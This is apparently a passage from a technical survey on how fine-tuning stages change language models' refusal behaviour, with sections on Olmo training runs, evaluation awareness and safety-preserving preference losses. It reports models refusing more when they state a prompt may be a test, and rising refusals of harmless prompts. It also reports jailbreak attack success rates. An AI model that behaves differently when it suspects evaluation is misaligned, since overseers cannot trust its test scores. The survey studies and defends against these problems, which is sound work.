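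The rise after chat training is harder to interpret. A base model often continues a request instead of answering it, so some of its responses are harmless only because they fail to help. Chat training teaches it to answer, which would raise the share of fulfilled requests even if its tendency to refuse harmful ones stayed the same. The result also depends on the judge, since Claude Opus rated the chat model safer than the base model.

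A low unsafe rate doesn't show that the instruction-following model learned to refuse, either, because the judge counted any response without substantial harmful help as safe, including an evasive or useless one. A model rewarded for meeting format constraints might write text that meets them and contains little else. Latif and colleagues did not give these models harmless requests, which would have shown whether they were still useful.

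If the model did learn to refuse, the behaviour may have come from earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written reasoning in the later part of pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. Reinforcement learning could have made refusals learned from this data more common without new examples.

The audit used one training run for each reward and one response to each prompt. It tested the base model with a plain text prompt and the others with a chat format, so some of the differences from the base model may come from the format. The audit cannot show whether reinforcement learning restores refusals that DPO removed, because these models never went through DPO.

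The mix of prompts may still help explain the full recipe's safety results. Instruction-following makes up 29% of the Think prompts and 22% of the Instruct prompts, while general chat makes up 20% of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts. If the two subjects had the same effects after DPO as on the base model, the Think mixture should be better for safety. At 7B, the safety average did rise in the Think model and fall in the Instruct model. But those models started from very different scores, and the number of prompts doesn't determine how often training used each subject. A developer could test the idea by repeating the final stage with one subject removed at a time.

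### From Olmo 3 Think to Olmo 3.1 Think

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run on the same prompts to step 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The two models therefore differ only in the extra steps.

| Measure | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 68.8 | 83.6 | +14.8 |
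| Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 25.6 | 71.7 | +46.1 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.7 | 92.3 | −7.4 |
| Do-Anything-Now prompts refused | 20.2 | 54.7 | +34.5 |
| IFBench (instruction-following) | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 |

Safety improved about twice as fast in the extra steps as in the first 750. The average rose 3.5 points over those first 750 steps, or about 0.5 per hundred, and then nearly 1 per hundred afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they ran out of computing time, while benchmark performance was still improving.

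Do-Anything-Now and WildJailbreak account for about three-fifths of the rise in the safety average, contributing 5.8 and 3.2 points respectively. The other four benchmarks rose by an average of nearly 9 points each. The change is broad and far larger than the differences between DPO seeds in the 1B models, although there is only one run.

Ability improved most in instruction-following, which was also the subject that lowered the unsafe rate most in the RL-Zero models. The two effects may share a cause. For instance, a model that checks each constraint in a prompt may also check more often whether it should answer at all. Nobody has tested this by continuing the run without the instruction-following prompts.

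#### Better recognition or more suspicion?

The model refused about 510 of the 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts at step 750 and 1,430 at step 2,300. It also refused about 19 of the 250 harmless ones, up from one. The measure of discrimination from signal detection theory separates these two changes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d'_{3.0} &= z(0.256) - z(0.003) \approx -0.66 + 2.75 = 2.1 \\
d'_{3.1} &= z(0.717) - z(0.077) \approx 0.57 + 1.43 = 2.0
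\end{aligned}
$$

The model became more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, but by this measure it became no better at telling them apart. DPO had done the opposite, making Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct more likely to answer both kinds.

The estimate for Olmo 3 Think is uncertain because it depends on about one refusal among the harmless prompts. If the true refusal rate on these prompts were 1% instead of 0.3%, $d'$ would be 1.7, and the extra training would have improved discrimination. A larger set of harmless jailbreak-style prompts could settle this.

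Even a pure shift in the threshold may be useful. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by about 920 and refusals of harmless ones by about 18, though real users send far more harmless requests than this benchmark contains. The actual rise may also be somewhat smaller than the measured one. WildGuard missed many refusals in the audit of 1B models, and if the longer training made refusals more explicit, WildGuard would have detected more of them.

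### Stated evaluation awareness

Reasoning models sometimes write that a request might be a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. A model that refuses only when it suspects a test would be less safe in use than its scores suggest.

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran open models on about 19 safety benchmarks and used a separate language model to flag reasoning that suggested the prompt might be a test. About 3–6% of responses contained such reasoning, and in those responses the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the others. Manipulating the reasoning lowered refusal rates. The share of responses with stated awareness nearly doubled between Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, over the same training steps in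 which refusals rose.

In another experiment, researchers added statements about testing to the reasoning of eight open models where it lacked them, and removed them where it had them. The result was less worrying, because the models' answers changed only slightly on most benchmarks.

#### When awareness appears

An informal study from June 2026 followed the Olmo checkpoints more closely, using the same judge instructions as Goodfire and the Institute. It took 444 harmful prompts from five benchmarks and sampled eight responses to each at every checkpoint. Awareness was rare in the base model, common after SFT and much less common after DPO. Between steps 50 and 2,300 of reinforcement learning, awareness rose by about half on average and more than doubled on Fortress, a benchmark with longer and more realistic prompts.

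The model probably learned to state awareness by imitating its SFT data. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, 21% of the SFT answers, which DeepSeek R1 wrote, contained stated awareness, compared with 8% of the chosen DPO answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. The fall in stated awareness during DPO is therefore surprising, because training the model to prefer the chosen answers should have made it more common.

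A reader objected that a draft of this work described switching judges partway through, which would make some comparisons between stages unreliable. The author replied that this description came from an older report and that the published results use GPT-5 mini as the judge at every stage.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) independently measured the same stages in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. GPT-5.4 graded each response from 0 (no awareness of being tested) to 3 (behaviour adapted to the test). The table gives the share of responses that scored above 0.

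| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Nearly all of these responses scored 1, which means weak or ambiguous signs. The 32B model's rise during reinforcement learning is probably real, but the 7B model's changes after SFT are small enough to be due to chance.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a much higher rate of verbalized evaluation awareness in Olmo 3.1 Think 32B than in its SFT and DPO checkpoints, measured on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and StrongReject. The rates after SFT and DPO were similar, so the sharp fall during DPO in the informal study may depend on the prompts or the judge. In all three sets of measurements, awareness in the 32B model rose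 during reinforcement learning.

It is unknown why models think about evaluators more after reinforcement learning, because this stage has no example answers from which they could copy the habit. Feng and colleagues suggest that it may be a by-product of learning to anticipate what earns a reward.

### How much of the rise awareness could explain

A simple calculation gives a rough size for the effect. Let $r$ be the refusal rate in responses without stated awareness, $v$ the share of responses with it, and $\delta$ the extra refusal rate in those responses. The overall refusal rate is then

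$$
R = r + v\,\delta
$$

If only $v$ changes, the refusal rate changes by $\delta$ times the change in $v$. Suppose awareness doubled from 3% to 6% and $\delta$ is 18 points, the top of the range that Goodfire and the Institute found. The refusal rate would then rise by 0.03 × 18, or about 0.5 points. The observed rise on harmful WildJailbreak prompts was 46 points.

Awareness is more common on some benchmarks, with rates from 12.6% to 51.8% in the main experiments by Feng and colleagues, which also included another reasoning model. Even if the extra training had moved Olmo from the bottom of that range to the top, the same 18-point gap would produce a rise of only about 7 points, or 15% of the total. The gap may also overstate the effect, because prompts that look like tests tend to be openly harmful, and models refuse such prompts more often anyway.

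Stated awareness of being tested is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise. But the calculation uses rates from other benchmarks and assumes that a model never recognises a test without stating it.

A model that thinks it is being tested may believe the test is about whether it will refuse or whether it can do the task. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that both kinds of awareness are associated with more refusals than no awareness, but that they predict refusal differently. The overall rate of awareness can therefore change without a similar change in the part that affects safety. These findings are correlations, and they vary from prompt to prompt.

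#### Awareness that the model does not state

Heidari and colleagues also looked for recognition inside the models. They built a direction in the activations from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt was addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. Even in the base models, this direction separated real conversations from benchmark prompts better than chance. The separation improved after SFT and then stayed about the same. The directions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning were almost identical.

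A model's position along this direction hardly predicted what it wrote, and the correlation with the judge's score stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers. On this evidence, the final stage made the 32B model mention tests more often without making it much better at recognising them. The direction may also pick up other differences between benchmarks and ordinary conversations, such as topic or format.

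A model can also continue to recognise tests after it stops mentioning them. OpenAI warns that a model's reasoning about oversight may not remain readable in its written reasoning as training continues. A low rate of stated test awareness is therefore weak evidence that a safety score reflects ordinary behaviour.

#### Neurons that affect both awareness and refusal

Researchers often test for this problem by suppressing a model's awareness of being tested and seeing whether it refuses less. Feng and colleagues show why this test can be misleading. They worked mainly with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and compared its activations in sentences about being tested with its activations in the other sentences of the same reasoning. They ranked about 1.8 million neurons by how much their activations differed, then held the top-ranked ones at their average value from the other sentences.

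Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced stated awareness of being tested to at most 1.4% in every model and benchmark in the main experiments, while fixing random neurons had little effect. In QwQ-32B, fixing enough neurons also reduced refusals, even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons.

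These neurons also write to the direction in the activations that controls refusal. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment but left the model's output along that direction unchanged. Awareness stayed low, and about half of the lost refusals came back. By comparing the two versions on SORRY-Bench, they divided the fall in refusals into three parts.

| Cause of the fall in refusals | Share |
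|---|---|
| The missing statements about tests | 4–10% |
| Weaker unstated awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |
| A direct effect on the refusal direction | 48–57% |

The share attributed to missing statements is an upper limit, and its uncertainty range includes zero. A developer who suppresses awareness this way and sees refusals fall could easily mistake a loss caused by the method itself for an effect of evaluation awareness.

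These shares come from an intervention on QwQ-32B, so they can't be applied directly to the rise in Olmo, but they do suggest another possible explanation for it. If the same neurons support both refusal and statements about testing, reinforcement learning could strengthen the two together without one causing the other. Feng and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 Think had more of these neurons than its SFT checkpoint and that the neurons responded more selectively, but the refusal experiments did not include Olmo.

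A direct test would sample many responses to each WildJailbreak prompt from Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, then compare how often the model refuses the same prompt when it says it may be being tested and when it doesn't. If refusals rose just as much between the two models in responses that never mention a test, stated awareness couldn't be the main cause. The informal study made this kind of comparison on Fortress. The difference in refusals between aware and other responses seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied widely between checkpoints. Prompts from real conversations would help control for unstated awareness, since the model has less reason to treat them as tests.

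### Little change after SFT in Gemini

The extra Olmo training shows that reinforcement learning can greatly change a safety score, but this need not happen in a production model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The SFT-only and released versions scored about the same on most safety measures.

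The tests covered unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, decisions in dilemmas about AI alignment, and awareness of being tested. The team also measured cheating on a programming task and searched for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 real user prompts. They had not expected the result, and they concluded that SFT is a good stage for changing Gemini's safety behaviour. They cautioned that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

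The comparison covers only the SFT model and the final model, so it would not show whether one later stage weakened refusals and another restored them. The SFT data could also carry effects of reinforcement learning if earlier models trained that way wrote some of the answers.

The Olmo Instruct models fit this pattern fairly well, since both finished within 3 points of their SFT averages, although individual benchmarks changed much more. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B does not fit it, because it finished almost 19 points above its SFT checkpoint. Nearly four-fifths of that gain came after step 750, so a developer who measured the effect of reinforcement learning at the first release would have concluded that it was small.

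## How to keep refusal stable during preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning after DPO sometimes makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, but developers can't count on it, so protecting refusals during DPO is safer. Filtering preference pairs by CHES score, relabelling the pairs that caused a regression, and adding safety text late in pretraining may help. Developers can also change the mixture of preference pairs, the loss, and the order in which the model learns safety and helpfulness.

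### The mixture of preference pairs

#### How many safety pairs to include

In an early experiment, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared training an 8B Aya 23 model on general preference pairs alone, on safety pairs alone, and on general pairs with about 15% safety pairs. The data covered six languages, and GPT-4 picked the better of two answers to each prompt. The table gives the share of harmful answers for the 15% mixture.

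| Training | Harmful by GPT-4's labels | Harmful by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| DPO after that SFT | 14.4% | 30.5% |
| DPO without it | 22.3% | 38.3% |

DPO after SFT gave the best general answers, which beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 67% for SFT alone. But it gave harmful answers slightly more often than SFT alone, according to both human and GPT-4 labels. Even with 15% safety pairs, DPO seems to have reversed a small part of the safety improvement from SFT. People considered far more answers harmful than GPT-4 did, so a developer relying on GPT-4 would have underestimated how many harmful answers remained.

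Later results show that the share of safety pairs alone is a poor predictor of whether refusal stays stable. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct stopped refusing many jailbreaks even though about a tenth of the prompts in the Olmo 3 Instruct preference data came from safety datasets. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, refusals fell sharply even though every prompt was a harmful request.

Which harms the safety pairs cover can also matter. Aakanksha and colleagues separated universal harms, which people recognise everywhere, from harms specific to a culture or country. After DPO with only culture-specific examples, the model gave harmful answers to 8.0% of prompts about universal harms, compared with 12.2% with only universal examples and 12.9% with both kinds. The reason is unclear, but the result suggests that safety examples can also protect against harms they don't describe.

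#### Pair refusals with compliance

A safety pair gives the clearest signal when the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies with a harmful request. If both answers are refusals, training can lower the probability of the chosen one (likelihood displacement) and weaken refusal.

Useful pairs are hard to collect from a model that already refuses reliably. If the model refuses each harmful prompt 95% of the time, four sampled answers will include both a refusal and a harmful answer for only about 19% of prompts, and sixteen will include both for about 56%. A developer can use harder prompts, draw more samples, or take harmful answers from another model. Answers from another model may be very unlikely under the model in training, which makes the problems with rejected answers more severe.

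Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, used harder prompts, which were jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. They sampled several answers to each prompt, had a judge score how harmful the answers were, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than a set threshold. They also trained three models on pairs of answers written by Llama 2 7B. Attacks on these models succeeded 1.7–3.1% of the time, compared with 0.6–0.9% when each model trained on its own answers. Reusing one model's pairs to train others can therefore save much of the work, but the resulting models are somewhat less safe.

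#### Add harmless lookalikes

If every jailbreak-style prompt in the data is harmful, the model can learn to refuse any prompt in that style, whatever it requests. Adding harmless prompts in the same style, with an answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one, makes this shortcut less useful. With 800 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, refusing them all is correct 80% of the time. With 500 of each, it is correct only half the time, so the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to do better.

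These pairs also train the model to comply with prompts that look like attacks. If it learns to comply based on style alone, it may also answer harmful prompts written the same way. During DPO, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct came to answer almost all of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts but also nearly half of the harmful ones. Its published scores aren't enough to tell whether these pairs caused the change, because the rest of the preference data also changed the model's weights. It is safest to check both the harmless and harmful prompts in such a benchmark whenever the data balance changes.

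### Limiting how far the model moves

#### A larger β

A larger $\beta$ lets DPO reach the same loss with a smaller change in the model, but it doesn't make the first steps smaller. The gradient of the loss is proportional to $\beta$, so with a larger value the gradient starts larger and shrinks sooner. A larger $\beta$ limits the total change only if training runs long enough for the gap between the two answers in each pair to approach its target. It also controls only that gap, so it doesn't rule out displacement.

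#### A separate KL penalty

A developer can add a penalty that covers all possible answers, and can compute it on harmful prompts, where the reference model usually refuses:

$$
\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{DPO}} + \kappa\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)
$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. As a simplified example, consider only whether the model refuses, and suppose the reference refuses a prompt 95% of the time. The divergence is about 0.02 if the trained model refuses 90% of the time, and about 0.33 if it refuses 60% of the time. The penalty is therefore much larger for a collapse in refusal than for a small decline, and a model can lose several percentage points of refusal with little penalty.

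A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes, such as over-refusals or harmful answers to particular jailbreaks. A strong penalty can keep a model safe by preventing it from learning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests a KL penalty and three other interventions during fine-tuning. Its criteria require a defence to prevent broad misalignment while the model still learns harmless tasks and writes coherent text, which would expose a penalty that works only by blocking learning.

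The strength of the penalty can vary with the estimated risk of an update, as in risk-adaptive regularisation (Goel and colleagues, 2026). For example, a developer could set $\kappa$ to 0.1 for a batch of mathematics problems and to 1 for a batch of requests about weapons. This leaves the model freer to learn from ordinary data. However, the risk estimate may miss general preference pairs that weaken refusals without looking risky. A method that judges each batch by its content would give those pairs the weakest penalty.

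#### The learning rate

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) found that when fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe, the cause is often a badly chosen learning rate, batch size or number of steps. Better choices reduced unsafe responses, and the paper disputes the common view that the loss of safety is inevitable.

Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 3B show how sensitive preference training can be. Their safety pairs are meant to make the model refuse more attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the accuracy on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test.

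| Learning rate | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6% | 51.4% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7% | 51.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9% | 50.7% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 48.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.9% | 26.1% |

The lowest learning rate left the model about where it had started, at 7.6%. The highest made attacks more successful again and reduced MMLU accuracy almost to chance. When general preference pairs erode refusals, a low learning rate should limit the erosion, but it would also limit what the model learns about everything else.

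### Adding an imitation loss

An imitation term, which is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, counters likelihood displacement directly:

$$
\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \mu \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)
$$

After one small step on a pair, the chosen answer's log-probability now changes by approximately

$$
\eta\Bigl[\beta\bigl(1-\sigma(u)\bigr)\bigl(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\bigr) + \mu\lVert g_c\rVert^2\Bigr]
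$$

where, as before, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u$ is the quantity inside the logistic function, and $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Suppose that $\lVert g_c\rVert^2 = 1$, $g_c\cdot g_r = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training, the DPO part is 0.05 × (1 − 2) = −0.05, so the chosen answer gains probability only if $\mu$ is above 0.05. Once $u$ has reached 5, the DPO part is about −0.0007. The same $\mu$ now far outweighs it, and training on this pair has become almost pure imitation.

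In the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues, an imitation term prevented the collapse. It needs no extra labels and little extra computing time, but it makes the chosen answers more likely even when they comply with harmful requests. It protects only behaviour that appears in those answers, as Yuan's experiment on company filings showed.

Jian and colleagues combine imitation and preference training in another way. They treat SFT as an inner problem whose solution supplies the starting point for DPO, and add a penalty whenever the rejected answer has the longer gradient:

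$$
\gamma\,\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert g_r\rVert - \lVert g_c\rVert\bigr)
$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of this penalty. The product $g_c\cdot g_r$ cannot exceed $\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert$, so if the rejected answer's gradient is no larger than the chosen one's, the product is at most $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$. A small DPO step on the pair then can't make the chosen answer less likely, although steps on other pairs still can. The method did better than ordinary DPO on reasoning and summarisation, but Jian and colleagues did not test refusals.

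### Treating safety as a constraint

Ordinary preference data combine helpfulness and safety in a single label. A constrained method separates the two and trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harm in its answers within a limit.

#### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced this approach for language models. People compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $R$. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model $C$, which should score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

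The objective is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta) \le 0 \\
&J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d
\end{aligned}
$$

The averages are over training prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. The developer sets $d$, and a higher value demands a lower average cost. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into an adjustable penalty:

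$$
\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \bigl[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\bigr]
$$

Training alternates between the model and the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives this update rule for the multiplier:

$$
\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate. For the model, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier doesn't also mean large steps. Apart from clipping, each answer's effect then depends on

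$$
A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}
$$

where $A_R$ and $A_C$ are its advantages in reward and cost, meaning how far each is above what was expected.

Suppose that a detailed harmful answer has $A_R = 1$ and $A_C = 0.8$, and that $\lambda = 1$. The combined advantage is (1 − 0.8)/2 = +0.1, so training makes this answer more likely. If the constraint is currently violated, with $J_C = 0.5$, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the update is

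$$
\ln\lambda = 0 + 0.5\times 1\times 0.5 = 0.25, \qquad \lambda \approx 1.28
$$

The combined advantage of the same answer is now (1 − 1.03)/2.28, or about −0.01, so training starts to make it less likely. If the model later becomes safe enough that $J_C = -0.5$, the next update lowers $\lambda$ to about 0.93, which gives helpfulness more weight again.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca 7B, an early assistant built on Meta's first LLaMA model, and added newly discovered attacks from the second round on. The share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also found the final model more helpful. When they instead used a fixed weight for the cost, very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Moderate weights worked better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier.

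Alpaca gave harmful answers about half the time, so the experiment shows that the method can teach safety to a poorly aligned model, but not that it would preserve a modern model's refusals during general preference training. The method also requires two sets of human comparisons, two additional models and reinforcement learning.

The constraint also has a weakness, because it limits only the average cost. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +5, the average is −0.4. With $d = 0$, the model satisfies the constraint even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. Adding harmless prompts to the training set can also lower the average, even if the model's answers to harmful prompts stay the same.

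Later methods changed the constraint or how it is enforced. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method balances reward against cost during generation, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty.

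#### Constrained DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds the constraint to DPO. With $\lambda$ fixed, the problem becomes ordinary preference optimisation with the reward $R - \lambda C$, so pairs ranked by that score can be used as DPO data.

The value of $\lambda$ can determine which answer is chosen. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The harmful answer scores higher only if $\lambda$ is below 2/3. A developer who changes $\lambda$ therefore has to rank the pairs again before training. The approach avoids reinforcement learning, but it still needs a cost model and limits only the average harm.

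#### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, argue that a limit on average harm is too weak where even rare violations matter. Their starting point is a rule that the model must never give an unsafe answer, which they express by giving every such answer a reward of minus infinity. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a simple change to the preference data leads to the same ideal solution:

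- If the chosen answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, discard the pair.

The only extra information needed is a safe or unsafe label for each answer. An optional margin $\Delta$ then strengthens the pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one:

$$
\ell = -\log\sigma\bigl(u - (h_r - h_c)\,\Delta\bigr)
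$$

Here $h_c$ and $h_r$ are 1 if the chosen or rejected answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, after any swap. With $\Delta = 2$, the gradient from a pair with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one is initially scaled by 0.88 instead of 0.5, the same as under Bhalla and colleagues' reward shaping with $\lambda = 2$. The two methods differ when the original label favours harmful compliance, because reward shaping weakens the pair's effect and SafeDPO reverses the preference.

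Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on a publicly available safety dataset of about 27,000 pairs. They report that SafeDPO made the models much safer while keeping helpfulness competitive with other methods. They also tested a baseline that only removes pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe, and concluded that this filtering is not enough without training against unsafe answers.

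SafeDPO's ideal solution gives unsafe answers zero probability, but a real training run ends long before reaching it. The method also keeps pairs in which both answers are safe, including two refusals of the same harmful request. The margin has no effect on those pairs, so the displacement that Razin and colleagues found could still occur. Since refusing a harmless question counts as safe, only the helpfulness preferences in the data can discourage over-refusal.

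| Method | Limit on harm | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Reward and cost models, reinforcement learning | A few very harmful answers can fit within the average |
| Constrained DPO | Average cost | A cost model, new rankings when $\lambda$ changes | The same |
| SafeDPO | No unsafe answers, in theory | A safety label for each answer | Wrong labels, pairs of two refusals |

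SafeDPO is the easiest of the three to add to an existing DPO stage, because a developer can label the pairs once and keep the rest of the training code nearly unchanged.

### Making refusals last beyond the opening

All of these losses can produce a model that refuses in its first few words and would continue a harmful answer once it had started one. Qi and colleagues deepened refusals by training on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. For a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h_{\le k}$, and a refusal $r$, the loss is

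$$
-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})
$$

Varying $k$ teaches the model to stop at different points, which might help during DPO. Suppose again that training raises the probability of a harmful opening to 50%. A model that completes 90% of such answers would give harmful help 45% of the time, while one that has learned to stop in 90% of them would give it 5% of the time.

The same examples could become preference pairs. The prompt would include the harmful opening, the chosen continuation would be a refusal, and the rejected continuation would be the rest of the harmful answer. It is still unknown whether such pairs would protect refusals through a large general DPO stage. The pairs could also make a model interrupt good answers on sensitive subjects, so the data should include harmless answers with alarming openings.

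#### Reasoning before refusing

Hu and colleagues blame the weakness on a lack of reasoning. They argue that models learn to recognise superficial signs of harm and respond with a stock refusal. To test this, they ranked the attention heads in the early layers by how useful they were for telling true answers from false ones in reasoning tasks, and switched off the top 10%. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens.) Simple classifiers applied to the model's activations could then separate true and false answers only about as well as chance, but could still separate safe and unsafe answers almost perfectly.

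This shows that the model can represent safety without those heads. It is weaker evidence about why the model refuses, because a classifier that reads activations doesn't measure what the model does with them. Hu and colleagues also ran benchmarks before and after the change, and report that the results support the same conclusion.

They next fine-tuned base models on examples that explain step by step why a request is or isn't harmful before responding. In about 15% of the remaining failures, the reasoning and the answer disagreed, with sound reasoning before a harmful answer or flawed reasoning before a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the whole output as a unit. Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates separate losses for the reasoning and the answer, and gives more weight to the part where the two outputs differ more in harmfulness:

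$$
\ell = w_{\text{reas}}\,\ell_{\text{reas}} + w_{\text{ans}}\,\ell_{\text{ans}}, \qquad
w_{\text{reas}} = \frac{d_{\text{reas}}}{d_{\text{reas}} + d_{\text{ans}}}, \qquad
w_{\text{ans}} = \frac{d_{\text{ans}}}{d_{\text{reas}} + d_{\text{ans}}}
$$

Each $d$ is the chosen output's harmfulness score minus the rejected output's for that part. If the chosen and rejected outputs score 1 and 2 for the reasoning and 1 and 5 for the answer, the differences are −1 and −4, and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The formula works less well when the differences have opposite signs. Differences of +1 and −4 give weights of −0.33 and 1.33, and differences of +1 and −1 lead to division by zero.

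The table shows the share of attacks using SORRY-Bench requests that succeeded at each training stage, averaged over 20 kinds of attack, with MMLU accuracy in brackets.

| Model | SFT with safety data | That SFT, then DPO | SFT with safety reasoning | That SFT, then weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.0% (43.8%) | 9.1% (41.5%) | 7.6% (44.1%) | 3.4% (45.2%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.3% (52.0%) | 1.0% (50.6%) | 7.6% (51.6%) | 0.6% (48.5%) |
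| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% (60.5%) | 1.0% (58.0%) | 5.4% (58.9%) | 0.8% (58.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% (48.3%) | 3.8% (41.5%) | 6.6% (55.4%) | 0.9% (54.7%) |

Ordinary and weighted DPO started from different checkpoints, so weighted DPO's lead may come partly from the reasoning data rather than the weighting. The lead was only a few tenths of a point for the two Llama 3 models. It was larger for Llama 2 and Mistral, mainly because of attacks in other languages. Hu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same data with Llama 3.1 8B and reported that the weighted loss did better on safety and MMLU.

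Ordinary DPO also appears to have lowered Mistral's MMLU accuracy by about 7 points, while weighted DPO hardly changed it. However, the paper reports the same accuracy and spread for Mistral and Llama 2 under ordinary DPO, to two decimal places, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

STAIR, which also trains models to reason about safety, did better than Alignment-Weighted DPO when both methods started from the Llama 3.1 8B assistant. After three rounds of STAIR training, attacks on the model succeeded 1.3% of the time and its MMLU accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 2.9% and 65.3% for Alignment-Weighted DPO. Hu and colleagues point out that Alignment-Weighted DPO, their method, needs only one round.

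MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, so these results don't show how selective the refusals are. All the preference pairs came from safety prompts, so a developer who uses the method would still have to test whether the refusals survive later general preference training.

### Which stage comes first

#### Safety before helpfulness

Later helpfulness training does not always erase safety. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied models that carry out tasks with simulated tools. Safety in these tasks rarely means refusing. In one, the user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the medical record, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

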